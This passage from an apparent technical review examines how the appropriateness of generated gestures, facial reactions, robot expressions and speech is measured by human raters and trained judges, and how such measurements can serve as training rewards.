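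$$\mathbb{E}\big[s(x,y)-s(x,y')\big]=b\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(x,y)-L(x,y')\big]$$

because both motions come from the same system and look equally human on average. A system that ignores the speech therefore scores 50 per cent, however lifelike it is. The mismatched human motion that came second in 2020 would also score 50 per cent.

For real people's motion, raters preferred the matched version 74.0 per cent of the time when the avatar's whole body moved and 75.4 per cent when only its upper body did. A gesture made for one sentence often suits another, which could explain why these scores are so far below 100. If a fraction $q$ of the swapped motions fits just as well as the original, and raters always spot the rest, the expected score is $1-q/2$, or 75 per cent when $q=0.5$. Raters could equally have missed some of the mismatches, and the percentage alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

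The best systems scored 60.5 and 59.7 per cent. They covered roughly 40 per cent of the distance from chance to human motion.

The clearest evidence that the new test measured something different comes from GestureMaster, a system that joins together hand-picked clips of recorded motion. Raters found its full-body motion slightly more human-like than the motion-capture recordings, with a median of 71 against 70, yet they preferred its matched motion only 57.1 per cent of the time. The system with the best full-body appropriateness had a human-likeness score of just 36. (GestureMaster's win over the recordings partly reflects flaws in the recordings, especially in the fingers.)

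Human-likeness still influenced the appropriateness judgements somewhat. In a clip-by-clip analysis, Kucherenko and colleagues found that the two were correlated at 0.26 for the full body and 0.32 for the upper body, compared with 0.51 in the 2020 data. Two clips from the same system can still differ in quality, and raters seem to favour the better-looking one. The organisers suggest pairing clips with similar human-likeness ratings in future.

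The fix also made the test less sensitive. Of the 45 pairs of full-body conditions, 40 differed significantly in human-likeness but only 13 in appropriateness. A choice among three answers gives less information than a rating on a 100-point scale, though the systems may also have been nearly equal in appropriateness.

Matched pairs also measure something narrower than appropriateness. Kucherenko and colleagues also call it "specificity". A listener who gives the same gentle nod to every remark may never do anything out of place but would score 50 per cent, because the nods for different remarks look the same. LaMDA's developers had to label sensibleness and specificity separately for much the same reason.

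### The 2023 challenge and the conversation partner

*The GENEA Challenge 2023* (Kucherenko, Woo and colleagues, 2023) kept the matched pairs but let raters say how strongly they preferred one video. It scored the five possible answers from −2 (clear preference for the mismatched motion) to 2 (clear preference for the matched motion), with chance at zero. With 600 raters, motion from real people averaged 0.81 and the best of 14 systems averaged 0.39. Most of the submitted systems scored between about 0.10 and 0.27.

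A second test came closer to listener generation. The organisers chose 29 moments in which the avatar was listening and the recorded person visibly adapted to the speaker, for instance by nodding. Each model generated the avatar's motion twice, first using the real conversation partner's speech and movement and then using those of a partner from another conversation. The avatar's own speech stayed the same. Raters saw both motions alongside the real partner and chose the one better suited to the interaction.

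| Test | Raters | Real people | Best system | No link to the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, median rating from 0 to 100 | 125 | 81 | 50 | 56 (measured) |
| 2022, full body, matched motion preferred | 247 | 74.0% | 60.5% | 50% |
| 2022, upper body, matched motion preferred | 304 | 75.4% | 59.7% | 50% |
| 2023, fit to the avatar's own speech, −2 to 2 | 600 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 2023, fit to the conversation partner, −2 to 2 | 423 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0 |

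The systems showed little reaction to their partner that raters could recognise as fitting. The human score of 0.63 is somewhat inflated. No recording exists of the same person saying the same words to someone else, so the organisers had to take the mismatched human motion from a different conversation, and it clashed with the avatar's own speech as well as with the partner's behaviour. A baseline model that never received the partner's behaviour scored −0.01, as expected.

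Two systems scored significantly below zero, meaning raters preferred the motion made for the wrong partner. Kucherenko and colleagues could not explain this, though the artificially recombined conversations may have made the models perform worse. One of the two systems had the best score for fitting its own speech, so fit to one part of the context doesn't guarantee fit to another.

### Claims of near-human appropriateness

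Most research papers still do not control for human-likeness when they measure appropriateness. Nagy and colleagues reviewed 24 gesture-generation papers published since 2022 at leading graphics and vision conferences. The models in these papers can be paired in 276 ways, but the papers' human evaluations directly compared only 19 of those pairs. Several papers reported appropriateness close to or higher than that of real human motion. Nagy and colleagues reject these results as evidence of near-human appropriateness because the studies did not control for human-likeness. GestureMaster might well have matched real human motion too if raters had scored its appropriateness directly.

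Two gesture papers still compare systems in ways that allow this confusion. In the main comparison in *RoboGesture* (2026), 100 participants choose between different systems' videos for the same audio, with about 20 votes per pair. Participants judge rhythm and meaning separately, as the GENEA organisers had recommended. But when one system's motion looks more natural, participants may prefer it on "semantic accuracy" partly because its arms move more smoothly. In *DuoGesture* (2026), participants rate naturalness, diversity and alignment with the speech on five-point scales, and a single question covers both content and timing. Such studies can show that people prefer a system, but they give weaker evidence about why.

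### Computing appropriateness without raters

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, and a reward may have to score many thousands of outputs during training, so it would be convenient to compute appropriateness from recordings instead. The GENEA organisers compared several common measures with their 2022 ratings, and only the Fréchet distance correlated significantly with human-likeness (rank correlation of about −0.5). This distance cannot measure appropriateness, because it stays the same when all the motions are shuffled among the speech clips.

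The REACT challenges on facial reactions, which began in 2023, compute appropriateness from a set of acceptable reactions for each situation. *REACT 2025* (Song, Spitale and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset built for this purpose, with 23 speakers and 137 listeners. Each listener had a video call with one of the speakers, who led them through 23 short sessions in a fixed order, including quizzes, film scenes and mock interviews. The speakers used prepared sentences to keep the content similar across calls. The challenge counts every listener's reaction in a session as appropriate to anything a speaker does in that session, even if the listener was talking to a different speaker. The dataset has 2,856 recorded sessions, which gives about 124 reactions for each of the 23 sessions.

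Unlike a single reference recording, this set lets a model match any of several reactions without penalty. However, nobody has judged whether the reactions are appropriate, so the set includes a bored listener's reaction along with everyone else's. The set also covers a whole session, so it gives little information about which reaction suits which moment.

The challenge describes a reaction by 25 numbers per frame, which include the strength of 15 facial muscle movements and the probabilities of eight expressions. Let $\mathcal{A}(x)$ be the set of appropriate reactions for speaker behaviour $x$. For a generated reaction $\hat{y}$, the two measures of appropriateness are

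$$\mathrm{FRDist}(\hat{y})=\min_{y\in\mathcal{A}(x)}\mathrm{DTW}(\hat{y},y),\qquad \mathrm{FRCorr}(\hat{y})=\max_{y\in\mathcal{A}(x)}\mathrm{CCC}(\hat{y},y)$$

Both compare $\hat{y}$ with the real reaction closest to it. Dynamic time warping (DTW) stretches and compresses the timing of two sequences until they line up as well as possible, then adds up the differences that remain, so a lower FRDist is better. The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) measures whether two sequences rise and fall together around the same level. For sequences $u$ and $v$ with means $\mu_u,\mu_v$ and variances $\sigma_u^2,\sigma_v^2$, it is

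$$\mathrm{CCC}(u,v)=\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(u,v)}{\sigma_u^2+\sigma_v^2+(\mu_u-\mu_v)^2}$$

It equals 1 for identical sequences, so a higher FRCorr is better. Listeners' reactions to the same session differ in length, so the 2025 challenge first uses a trained network to convert each reaction into a fixed-length code, then compares the codes.

FRVar and FRDiv measure diversity. FRVar is how much a generated reaction varies over time, so it is zero for a frozen face. FRDiv is how much the reactions a model generates for the same speaker behaviour differ from each other, so it is zero if they are all the same, even if they are lively. Neither measures whether the variation fits the speaker.

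A still face can score very well on FRDist but poorly on FRCorr. Its CCC is zero because its covariance with any other sequence is zero. But if even one of the 124 listeners sat almost motionless through the session, the still face is close to that listener's behaviour, so its FRDist can be very good.

The averaging problem can also return, even with many references. Suppose that real reactions vary independently around a common average in 100 features, with a normal distribution and a variance of 1 in each. Even the nearest of 124 references is then far away, because there are so many dimensions. The squared distance to the nearest reference is about 67 from the average reaction and about 140 from a new real reaction. Time warping would change these figures, which use ordinary squared distance, but the example shows how a bland reaction can score better than a real one.

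ResDiffFRG, a September 2026 paper on facial reaction generation, reports that nearly deterministic models get a better FRDist than more varied ones while showing almost no diversity. FRDist scores each reaction separately, so giving the same safe reaction ten times doesn't worsen a model's score. Rewarding a low FRDist alone would therefore encourage the flatness that developers wanted to remove.

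FRCorr has a different weakness. A baseline that simply copies the speaker's face scored surprisingly well on it, which Song and colleagues attribute to listeners often mirroring the person they are talking to. But an exact copy would include the mouth movements of the speaker's words, which a human observer would presumably find bizarre. FRCorr doesn't necessarily favour bland output, since the trained model with the highest score, 0.58, was also the most diverse.

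The GENEA challenge uses "appropriateness" to mean people's ability to recognise which motion belongs to which context, whereas the REACT challenge uses it to mean similarity to something a real listener did in a comparable context. A high REACT score would be more convincing if raters also preferred the model's matched reactions to its mismatched ones.

### Avatars, questions and raters

Even a well-designed comparison depends on what the raters see. The 2022 GENEA avatar had no eyes or mouth, which kept attention on the body but made it easier for synthetic motion to match human motion. On this avatar, even real human motion scored only 63 to 70 out of 100 for human-likeness. The papers that Nagy and colleagues examined more closely used everything from two-dimensional stick figures to several different 3D bodies, so their scores aren't comparable. *Perceptually Grounded and Semantics-Aware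 Evaluation for Holistic Co-Speech Gesture Generation* (2026) addresses this by retraining existing models on one dataset and rendering all outputs the same way. When raters judge faces, the listener's looks could also sway them, which is a reason to remove identity from the faces.

The wording of the question also matters. Nagy and colleagues found studies that asked about "rhythmic coherence", synchronisation, or which motion "corresponds better" to the words, and papers treat all of these as appropriateness. Someone who waves in perfect time with the phrase "I was so lonely" would score well on rhythmic coherence but perhaps badly on meaning. The GENEA studies asked about rhythm and meaning together, so we can't tell from their scores which of the two the systems lack. In 2020, a system that used only audio did well, which led the organisers to suspect that raters had paid little attention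 to meaning.

Appropriateness scores also depend on who the raters are, because gestures follow cultural norms. Of the 247 people in the full-body appropriateness study of 2022, 211 lived in the United Kingdom, and all spoke English as their first language. In the 2020 study, three of the 125 raters lived in Asia and one in Africa. These are reasonable choices for judging English speech, but the challenges do not establish whether raters in Lagos or Seoul would choose the same videos. REACT has a related problem with its recordings. Its listeners were mostly students and staff at the University of Leicester, and 90 of the 137 had a first language other than English. Pooling their reactions treats each one as acceptable for everyone, regardless of differences in custom.

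Raters with similar backgrounds also disagree. Kucherenko and colleagues found that the 2020 ratings of each system varied widely, which they attributed partly to personal preference and partly to how strict each rater was. Collecting more ratings makes the average more precise, but it doesn't make people agree. Suppose 60 per cent of raters find a hand on the heart sincere and 40 per cent find it theatrical. A reward based on the average would favour the gesture everywhere, although some of the disagreement might come from raters imagining different settings. If Leibo and colleagues' theory of appropriateness is right, telling raters the setting would reduce the disagreement.

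### From measurement to reward

A bias that merely blurs a ranking does more damage in a reward. If the reward is $a\,H(y)+b\,L(x,y)$, the model will improve whichever part is easier, and the GENEA results suggest that human-likeness is much easier than fit. So before using a measurement as a reward, a developer should check that the score falls when the output stays the same and the context changes:

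$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[r(x',y)\big]>0$$

Here $y$ is a fitting reaction to $x$, and $x'$ is an unrelated context. Any part of the reward that depends only on the output cancels.

This check is necessary but not sufficient. A reward with a large bonus for grinning and a small one for fit would pass it, and training would still produce grins where they are inappropriate, such as at a funeral. The developer also needs pairs of outputs that fit equally well but differ in energy or polish, and the reward should score both outputs about the same. The developer should not use the difference itself as the reward, because a quiet nod that suits almost any remark would score close to zero, and the model would learn to avoid it in favour of reactions that suit very few remarks.

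A reward for a one-to-many task must also give high scores to fitting reactions that look nothing like each other, as REACT's set of references allows. Scores like FRDist do not penalise repetition, so developers have to check diversity separately within each context. A model can produce varied reactions across the whole dataset and still always react to the same remark in the same way.

Reward design also requires scores for individual outputs. In the full-body study of 2022, roughly 900 answers per system estimated each system's score to within about three percentage points. That is precise enough to compare systems, but a system-level score doesn't show which of eight generated nods to reinforce. If 60 per cent of people would prefer a particular clip to its mismatched version, about 92 votes are needed for a 95 per cent confidence interval to exclude chance. With fewer votes, much of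 the difference between scores is noise, and GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation would magnify that noise whenever the outputs are about equally good. In practice, developers either collect relative judgements of outputs for the same context or train a judge model to predict what raters would say.

Finally, the score has to remain valid for outputs that training has changed. The Fréchet distance correlated with human-likeness among systems that teams had built in 2022, but that is weak evidence of what would happen if a model were trained directly to lower it. A judge's agreement with raters on today's outputs is weak evidence for the same reason. Developers need to show raters new outputs as training proceeds, with matched and mismatched contexts, and stop training when the reward keeps rising but the raters' preference for the matched versions does not.

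## Rewards from human ratings and comparisons

Liao and colleagues trained their listener model, GLARE, with supervised learning. They expect reinforcement learning to improve it further, but note that this would require a reward function that accurately reflects how people judge reactions. Chen and colleagues train their listener model without such a function. They ask people to rate its reactions, then convert the ratings directly into training pairs. This makes the model a fairly direct test of whether human judgements can make a listener's reactions more appropriate.

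### From ratings to training pairs

The model first learns to produce plausible reactions by imitation. For every frame of the speaker's video, one network extracts fine details of the face and pose, and another extracts the overall emotional tone. The language model combines these with the speaker's words and predicts the listener's expression and head pose.

This stage already limits how expressive the listener can become. When Chen and colleagues divide each facial parameter into 256 levels, they leave out the most extreme 1 per cent of values at each end. The model can't move beyond that range, whatever reward it later receives. They also add a smoothing penalty, which for a clip of $T$ frames is

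$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{temp}}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\lVert a_{t+1}-a_t\rVert^2$$

where $a_t$ contains the listener's expression and head pose in frame $t$. The penalty discourages jitter, but it is lowest for a face that doesn't move at all, so it may be one reason why the trained model moves less than real listeners.

For the preference stage, Chen and colleagues show annotators five candidate reactions to each clip, four generated and one recorded, together with the speaker. They render all five on a 3D head with a fixed face shape because they worry that annotators would otherwise confuse a realistic or attractive face with a fitting expression. The shared head removes that bias, although annotators may still favour smoother movement.

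Annotators rate each reaction for empathy, appropriateness, engagement and naturalness. The reward is a weighted sum of the four ratings:

$$r(x,y)=\alpha_{\mathrm{emp}}\,r_{\mathrm{emp}}+\alpha_{\mathrm{app}}\,r_{\mathrm{app}}+\alpha_{\mathrm{eng}}\,r_{\mathrm{eng}}+\alpha_{\mathrm{nat}}\,r_{\mathrm{nat}}$$

The weights $\alpha$ add up to 1. Because the annotators also watch the speaker, the reward depends on the context $x$ as well as the reaction $y$. DPO then uses only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of the five reactions.

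Using only the extremes makes the labels more reliable. Suppose the random error in the scores is as large as the real differences between reactions, and both are normally distributed. If a developer took two of the five reactions at random and preferred the one with the higher score, the label would be wrong 25 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent for the highest and lowest of the five. But the model is then trained mostly on large contrasts, such as an attentive face against a vacant one, and learns less about choosing between two decent reactions.

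### Higher error, better ratings

Chen and colleagues tested the model on RealTalk, a dataset of 692 filmed dialogues totalling 115 hours. After the preference stage, the average appropriateness rating in their user study rose from 3.2 to 4.5 out of 5, but the model did worse on measures of imitation. Its L2 error, the average squared distance from the recorded reaction, rose by 18 per cent, and its Fréchet distance rose by 11 per cent.

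| Version | L2 error | Fréchet distance | Emotion error | Variation over time | Rated appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.0824 | 3.2425 | 4.52 | 0.0371 | 3.2 |
| Imitation, then DPO on human preferences | 0.0973 | 3.5842 | 4.35 | 0.0421 | 4.5 |
| DPO on random preferences | 0.3142 | 12.3549 | 15.25 | – | – |
| Imitation of preferred reactions | 0.1132 | 3.6791 | 5.52 | – | – |
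| Real listeners | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0478 | – |

The higher L2 error is expected, because squared error increases when a model moves away from the average reaction. The increase in Fréchet distance is harder to interpret. If annotators prefer attentive listeners to bored ones, training on their preferences should move the model away from the recordings, which contain both. But the distance would also increase if the model's movements had become slightly less natural.

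The emotion error compares the emotional tone of the generated face, as estimated by a separate network, with that of the recorded listener. It fell by about 4 per cent on RealTalk and by about 8 per cent on L2L-trevor, a second dataset with a single listener. The generated face's emotional tone came slightly closer to the recorded listener's, while its exact movements matched less well. Both drops in error are small compared with the jump in the ratings. This may be because a single smile at the wrong moment barely changes an average over hundreds of frames but can ruin a clip for the viewer.

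Movement also increased. On RealTalk, variation over time rose from 0.0371 to 0.0421, closing nearly half the gap to real listeners (0.0478). On L2L-trevor, it rose from 0.0814 to 0.0919, compared with 0.1254 for real listeners. Expressiveness and appropriateness therefore improved together here, in a model that was less expressive than real listeners both at the start and at the end.

This doesn't mean that the extra movement caused the better ratings. LM-listener, an earlier system in the same user study, varied more than the imitation-only model on both datasets but got the lowest appropriateness rating, 2.7. Another earlier system, MMLHG, varied least on both datasets but was rated 3.0, so the kind of movement evidently mattered. In one example from the paper, the speaker mentions people who "weren't sober" and MMLHG's listener smiles, while the preference-trained listener looks serious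 and attentive, a reaction that is more appropriate but, if anything, less expressive.

The controls give some idea of what the preference labels contributed. In one, Chen and colleagues ran DPO with random preferences, and the L2 error nearly quadrupled from its level after imitation. In theory, random labels should teach the model nothing. If $z$ is the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, the average loss for a pair with a coin-toss label is

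$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(z)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-z)$$

which is lowest at $z=0$, where the model weighs the two reactions exactly as its reference model did. In practice each pair gets only one label, so the model can fit the individual coin tosses and learn to reject good reactions. The control shows that this stage can ruin a model if the labels are bad, and that the real labels contained usable information. It doesn't show that the information was about appropriateness. For that, one would want a control that always prefers the liveliest reaction, or the smoothest.

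In the other control, the model imitated the preferred reactions. This raised the L2 error to 0.1132 and worsened the emotion error. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning from rejected reactions matters, which seems right. The result may also mean that annotators often preferred a generated reaction to the recorded one, since further imitation of recordings should have kept the error low, though overfitting to a small set of preferred reactions could also have raised it. The comparison uses only computed measures for both controls, so it doesn't show how people would have rated them.

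### How much the ratings can support

The user study had 25 participants, all university students or graduates aged 19 to 31. That is probably enough to detect a difference of 1.3 points. If participants' average ratings had a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error would be 0.12. The participants' similarity is a bigger problem, because people of similar age and education may share ideas about good listening that others do not. For example, a serious face that a student finds attentive might seem cold to someone else.

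Participants also rated the same four qualities that the reward had combined. This is a fair way to check whether training achieved its target, but it can't reveal a mistake in the target. If annotators and participants both tend to mistake a lively face for an empathetic one, this bias raises both the reward and the final rating. A more independent test would be to compare matched and mismatched motion, as the GENEA challenges did. Chen and colleagues could show each reaction with the wrong speaker and measure how far its appropriateness rating falls.

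The 4.5 is hard to interpret as an absolute level. Participants saw the reactions of all four systems to the same speaker, so they may have rated each system relative to the others. They also did not rate real listeners, so there is no human score for comparison.

The four ratings also rose together after the preference stage, appropriateness by 1.3 points, naturalness by 1.2, empathy by 0.7 and engagement by 0.5. The four systems ranked in the same order on all four criteria, and no system's average ratings for naturalness and appropriateness differed by more than 0.2. The better systems may be better on all four criteria, or participants may have formed one general impression and given much the same answer to every question.

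*The Effect of Empathic Expression Levels in Virtual Human Interaction* (2025) reports a similar pattern in an experiment where people talked to a virtual human. The version that responded to the user's facial cues had the highest average ratings for both natural movement and appropriate expression. Its advantage over a neutral version was statistically significant for naturalness but only marginal for appropriateness. The same change could have improved both qualities, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that users confused them.

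Giving each question to different people prevents anyone's answer to one from influencing their answer to the other. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 455 listeners to one of two questions about pairs of synthetic voices. One group chose the voice that sounded more like a real person, while the other chose the one they would prefer to talk to. The two groups' answers diverged. The drawback of this design is that it needs two groups of listeners to judge the same recordings.

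The weighted sum also allows high scores on other criteria to outweigh a low score for appropriateness. Suppose a speaker mentions that she has lost an umbrella. One listener looks stricken and scores 5 for empathy, 2 for appropriateness, 5 for engagement and 4 for naturalness. Another gives a small sympathetic grimace and scores 3, 5, 3 and 4. With equal weights, the stricken listener scores 4 overall and the other scores 3.75. If these are the highest and lowest overall scores in the group, DPO trains the model to prefer the stricken reaction, and the training pair doesn't include the low appropriateness score.

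Chen and colleagues could fix this without collecting new labels, because they have separate ratings for each criterion. For example, they could use a pair only if the winner is at least as appropriate as the loser. In *VA-Judger* (2026), which deals with generated video and sound, annotators instead choose the better of two clips and then mark the criteria that support their choice, so a developer can see why each clip won. They did this for 9,146 pairs of similar overall quality.

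### Five rounds of robot gestures

Chen and colleagues collected preferences about reactions from the model trained only by imitation. As DPO changes the model, the model starts to produce reactions that nobody has rated. In *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Salim and colleagues (2026) collected human feedback again after each round of training.

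The language model GPT-4.1 wrote gestures for Pepper, a humanoid robot, as short programs. Each command moves one joint to a given angle at a given speed. The robot spoke 50 everyday phrases, ten each for greeting, encouraging, apologising, explaining and collaborating. The phrases stayed the same in all five rounds, so only the gestures changed.

In each round, 50 new participants watched 20 videos each and rated the gestures from 1 to 5 for expressiveness, relevance and fluidity. This gave 1,000 evaluations per round, or 20 for each gesture. Of the three criteria, relevance is closest to appropriateness. Participants could also leave comments, such as "arms barely moved".

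Lee and colleagues used this feedback to fine-tune the model with DPO on comparisons between gestures. They also put the average ratings and a summary of the comments into the model's prompt, next to the rated gesture code. By the fifth round, all three ratings had improved significantly in every category. For example, relevance for encouraging phrases rose from 2.00 to 2.78. Expressiveness improved less, by at most 0.32 points in any category. Only about half of the ratings in the last round were above 3, so the gestures were still far from excellent.

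Ratings improved most right after the first feedback, then fell somewhat in the following rounds before recovering. A study that collected feedback only once would have missed the decline and recovery. However, every round used the same 50 phrases, and the prompt contained feedback on them, so the study shows that the model improved on phrases people had already commented on, but not whether it would do better on new ones.

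The gestures also became simpler. In the first round, the robot mostly raised its arms and opened its hands. Participants objected to the arm movements, and in the second round the model largely stopped using them. In the third round, the robot often just nodded. By the fourth, it had begun to bend forward when apologising, which no one had programmed as a gesture, and its arm movements were slower and more deliberate.

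Lee and colleagues infer from the comments that participants tolerated too little movement better than too much, especially when a natural head movement replaced unnecessary arm movements. Participants liked smooth movements and criticised gestures that were jerky, fast, exaggerated or unrelated to the words. These comments are suggestive, but they don't come from a controlled test of how much a robot should move. Pepper's speech system made it difficult to time gestures to the words, which favours simple gestures, and jerky motion is more noticeable when more of the body moves. A controlled test would need participants to rate the same gesture at several strengths, with equally smooth motion.

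Human feedback thus increased movement in one study and reduced it in the other. Chen and colleagues' listener started out too flat and moved more after training, while Pepper started out waving its arms a lot and moved them less. A reward for movement alone would have increased it in both. Pepper's ratings for expressiveness still rose, because participants associated expressiveness with fluid movement more than with large movements or many moving joints.

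The feedback also reduced variety. Without the feedback history in its prompt, the final model used the same four or five gestures in all categories. The way Lee and colleagues built the training pairs may have contributed. They produced 1,350 comparisons within the five categories, which matches 45 pairs per category, counted in both orders and separately for each of the three ratings. Most of the labels therefore compare a gesture for one phrase with a gesture for another, whereas DPO assumes that both outputs respond to the same context. A gesture rated highly for one apology can be preferred even for an apology it doesn't suit. This would push phrases in the same category towards the same gestures, but it doesn't explain why the gestures also spread across categories.

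The prompt history accounted for most of the overall improvement, but the gestures it produced with the original model were less fluid. DPO mainly improved relevance and fluidity.

### Choosing the stronger robot face

People often find it easier to compare two things than to score each one. *HAPI* (Yang, Liu et al., 2025) used comparisons to teach an android called Nikola to make facial expressions. An earlier system had searched for motor settings that an emotion-recognition network would classify as happy, but people gave low ratings to the faces it scored highest for happiness. The network had learned to sort human faces into categories, not to judge how convincing a robot's smile is.

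Six participants compared photographs of Nikola's face. For each of six emotions, they saw two images at a time and chose the stronger expression. With 100 images there are 4,950 possible pairs, too many for one person to judge for every emotion. Yang and colleagues therefore used merge sort, which sorts small groups and then merges them into larger ones. For 100 images it needs at most 573 comparisons.

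Merge sort saves comparisons by assuming that people are consistent. If someone finds face A stronger than B and B stronger than C, it places A above C and may never present that pair. Yang and colleagues report perfect agreement between the final rankings and the participants' choices, but merge sort guarantees this because it never presents a pair whose order is already implied by earlier choices. The agreement is therefore no evidence that participants would make the same choices again or that they agreed with each other.

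Yang and colleagues then trained a judge model for each emotion to predict these choices. For most emotions, the model predicted more than 80 per cent of choices correctly on images not used in training. The researchers used the models to guide a search on the real robot. Nikola made a face, a camera photographed it, the judge scored the photograph, and the search algorithm used the scores so far to choose the next motor settings. After 300 attempts, which took about 20 minutes, they kept the best faces.

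Thirty-three new raters judged the resulting expressions of anger, happiness and surprise to be more intense than those from both the earlier system and an expert design. Disgust and sadness looked clearly more intense only when compared with the expert design, and fear showed no clear difference. Yang and colleagues suggest that a faulty lip-corner motor may have limited some expressions.

The HAPI paper describes the new expressions as more "socially resonant", but participants only chose the stronger face, raters only scored intensity, and neither group saw a conversation. HAPI therefore learned to measure expressiveness. Its most intense happy face would be out of place at a funeral, and also after a mildly amusing remark. The ranking could still be useful if something else determined which emotion fits the moment and how strong it should be. The robot could then choose a face from the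 middle of the scale when a milder expression is appropriate.

### What the labels cost

The three projects also differ in how many human judgements they need and what a model can learn from them. *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026), which describes a music generator, gives figures for a procedure similar to that of Chen and colleagues. Experts rank four versions of a piece, and the pair with the largest difference is used for DPO training.

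| Source | What people do | Cost | What the labels can teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Rate five reactions to a speaker on four criteria | 20 ratings per training pair | Which reaction people prefer in that context |
| *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* | Rank four versions of a piece of music | About 8,000 clips for 2,000 pairs | Which version experts prefer for the same instructions |
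| Lee and colleagues | Rate each gesture on three criteria and comment on it | 60 ratings per gesture, 3,000 per round | How good a gesture is for a phrase, and sometimes why |
| Yang and colleagues | Choose the stronger of two faces | Up to 573 choices per person and emotion | The order of faces by strength of emotion |

Chen and colleagues' method turns 20 ratings into a single preference. Five ranked reactions contain ten pairs, so using all of them would give ten times as many labels, but many would compare reactions of similar quality, and more of the labels would be wrong. *EchoAvatar* is even more selective. Annotators pick the best and worst of eight motions, and training excludes pairs without a clear difference.

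Lee and colleagues get more comparisons out of their ratings, but the comparisons are not fully independent, because all 1,350 come from 150 averages, three for each of 50 gestures. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, two gestures with 20 ratings each have to differ by about 0.6 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Many pairs in the same category probably differ by less.

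Comparisons take little effort, but they can't show whether the preferred output is good. If participants had only chosen between Pepper's gestures from the first round and the fifth, a clear preference for the fifth would have hidden that about half of the final ratings were 3 or lower. Comments are slower to write and harder to turn into a reward, but they can show a developer what to change. A model can also apply them too literally. Complaints about arm movements, for example, made Pepper almost stop using its arms.

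The choices that are hardest for people are also hard to automate. In a pilot for *VA-Judger*, the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human judgements on only 60 per cent of 200 pairs of similar quality, where guessing would give 50 per cent. A developer who skips close pairs saves money but learns little about the small differences between a tactful reaction and a merely acceptable one.

Developers can keep using the same labels by training a judge on them, as *FMReward* (2026) does for 3D faces that move with recorded speech. The judge can score new outputs without new raters, but it learns only the criterion that the annotators applied, so a judge trained on choices of the stronger face will reward stronger faces.

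## Trained judges that score appropriateness in context

Training a model by reinforcement learning takes far more scores than people can give. In *GSRM*, Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues (2026) trained a speech model on 9,200 prompts. If five people had rated each of eight responses per prompt, one pass through the prompts would have taken 368,000 ratings. In *SpeechJudge*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) needed 69 people and two months to collect about 247,000 judgements of synthetic speech, and they value that work at about $70,000.

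A judge model removes this bottleneck by predicting the ratings. Whether its score measures appropriateness depends on the question the raters answered and on how much context the judge receives.

### A line that sounds angry out of context

Many speech judges receive no context about the situation in which the words are spoken. For SpeechJudge, annotators compared two synthetic readings of the same text and chose the one that sounded more natural and human-like. Neither the annotators nor the judge was given information about who was speaking to whom, or why. Other tools measure the strength of emotion in a recording, also without using the surrounding conversation.

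Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Expressive Appropriateness of Speech in Rich Contexts*, give an example of what such tools miss. A character called Joy speaks a line that could sound reproachful or even angry on its own, but in the conversation the most fitting delivery is restrained amusement. A tool that measures emotional strength would probably score a furious reading above the restrained one. A naturalness judge might score the two equally, since a good actor can make either sound human.

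### Planning how a line should sound

To score this kind of fit, Wang and colleagues built CEAEval, a dataset of Mandarin audiobooks and a judge trained on it. They collected 3,505 hours of recordings, and 18 graduate students annotated 16.1 hours with the story text in view. The main one of the 15 annotated dimensions is a score from 0 to 5 for how well the delivery fits the story. Others describe emotion, rhythm, intonation, and sounds such as sighs and laughter. The rest cover the text, the speaker, the recording conditions and how hard the line would be for a speech synthesiser.

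All 18 annotators scored the same 14.8 minutes of recordings and agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.87 for appropriateness, where 1 means perfect agreement. But Wang and colleagues also used those recordings to give the annotators feedback and align their standards, so agreement on the other recordings may be lower.

The scale measures expressiveness as well as fit. Its top band is for speech that is "highly appropriate, natural, and expressive", and the judge's instructions put "largely monotone" delivery in the second-lowest band. But a character numb with shock might well speak in a monotone. Annotators who know the story would presumably allow for that, but the wording favours lively readings.

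The judge works in two steps. First, a text-only language model, Qwen3-8B, takes the story and produces a plan for the line, with an emotion, one of six rhythms, one of four intonation patterns and a recording condition, such as a voice on the telephone. It does this 15 times, with between 1 and 15 lines of surrounding text, and the judge uses the most frequent plan. Then a second model, built on Qwen2.5-Omni, which accepts audio, writes a comparison of the recording with the plan and gives a score.

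In one of the paper's cases, a woman named Lin Nianlei tells her companion to cheer up, because nobody can change what has happened and tomorrow will be beautiful. The plan specifies a gentle emotion, soothing rhythm and rising intonation, while the recorded delivery is light and lively, with a curved intonation. The judge's written comparison mentions both differences but describes the delivery as suited to the context. Its final score is 4.0, the same as the human score.

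This tolerance is important because the planner produces only one plan, although most lines can be spoken well in several ways. If the judge penalised every departure from the plan, a generator trained on its scores would again learn to minimise error, measured against the plan instead of the reference recording.

### Training the judge

Wang and colleagues trained the judge in three stages. It first learned to reproduce another model's descriptions of all 3,505 hours of speech, which taught it to pick up tone of voice. It then learned from the human-scored lines, together with explanations that GPT-4o had written to justify each known score. The last stage was GRPO, which here improves the judge and not a speech generator. If $s$ is the human score and $\hat{s}$ the judge's, the reward is

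$$r(\hat{s},s)=\exp\!\big(-|\hat{s}-s|\big)+\exp\!\big(-|b(\hat{s})-b(s)|\big)$$

where $b$ rounds a score down to a whole number. The first term rewards closeness, and the second rewards landing in the same band of the scale. A perfect prediction earns 2.

Suppose the human score is 4.0 and the judge gives 3.6. The first term is $e^{-0.4}\approx 0.67$. The judge's score is in band 3 and the human score is in band 4, so the second term is $e^{-1}\approx 0.37$ and the reward is 1.04. If the judge gives 4.4, the error is the same size, but both scores are in band 4 and the reward is 1.67. When human scores are whole numbers, training with this formula therefore biases the judge upwards.

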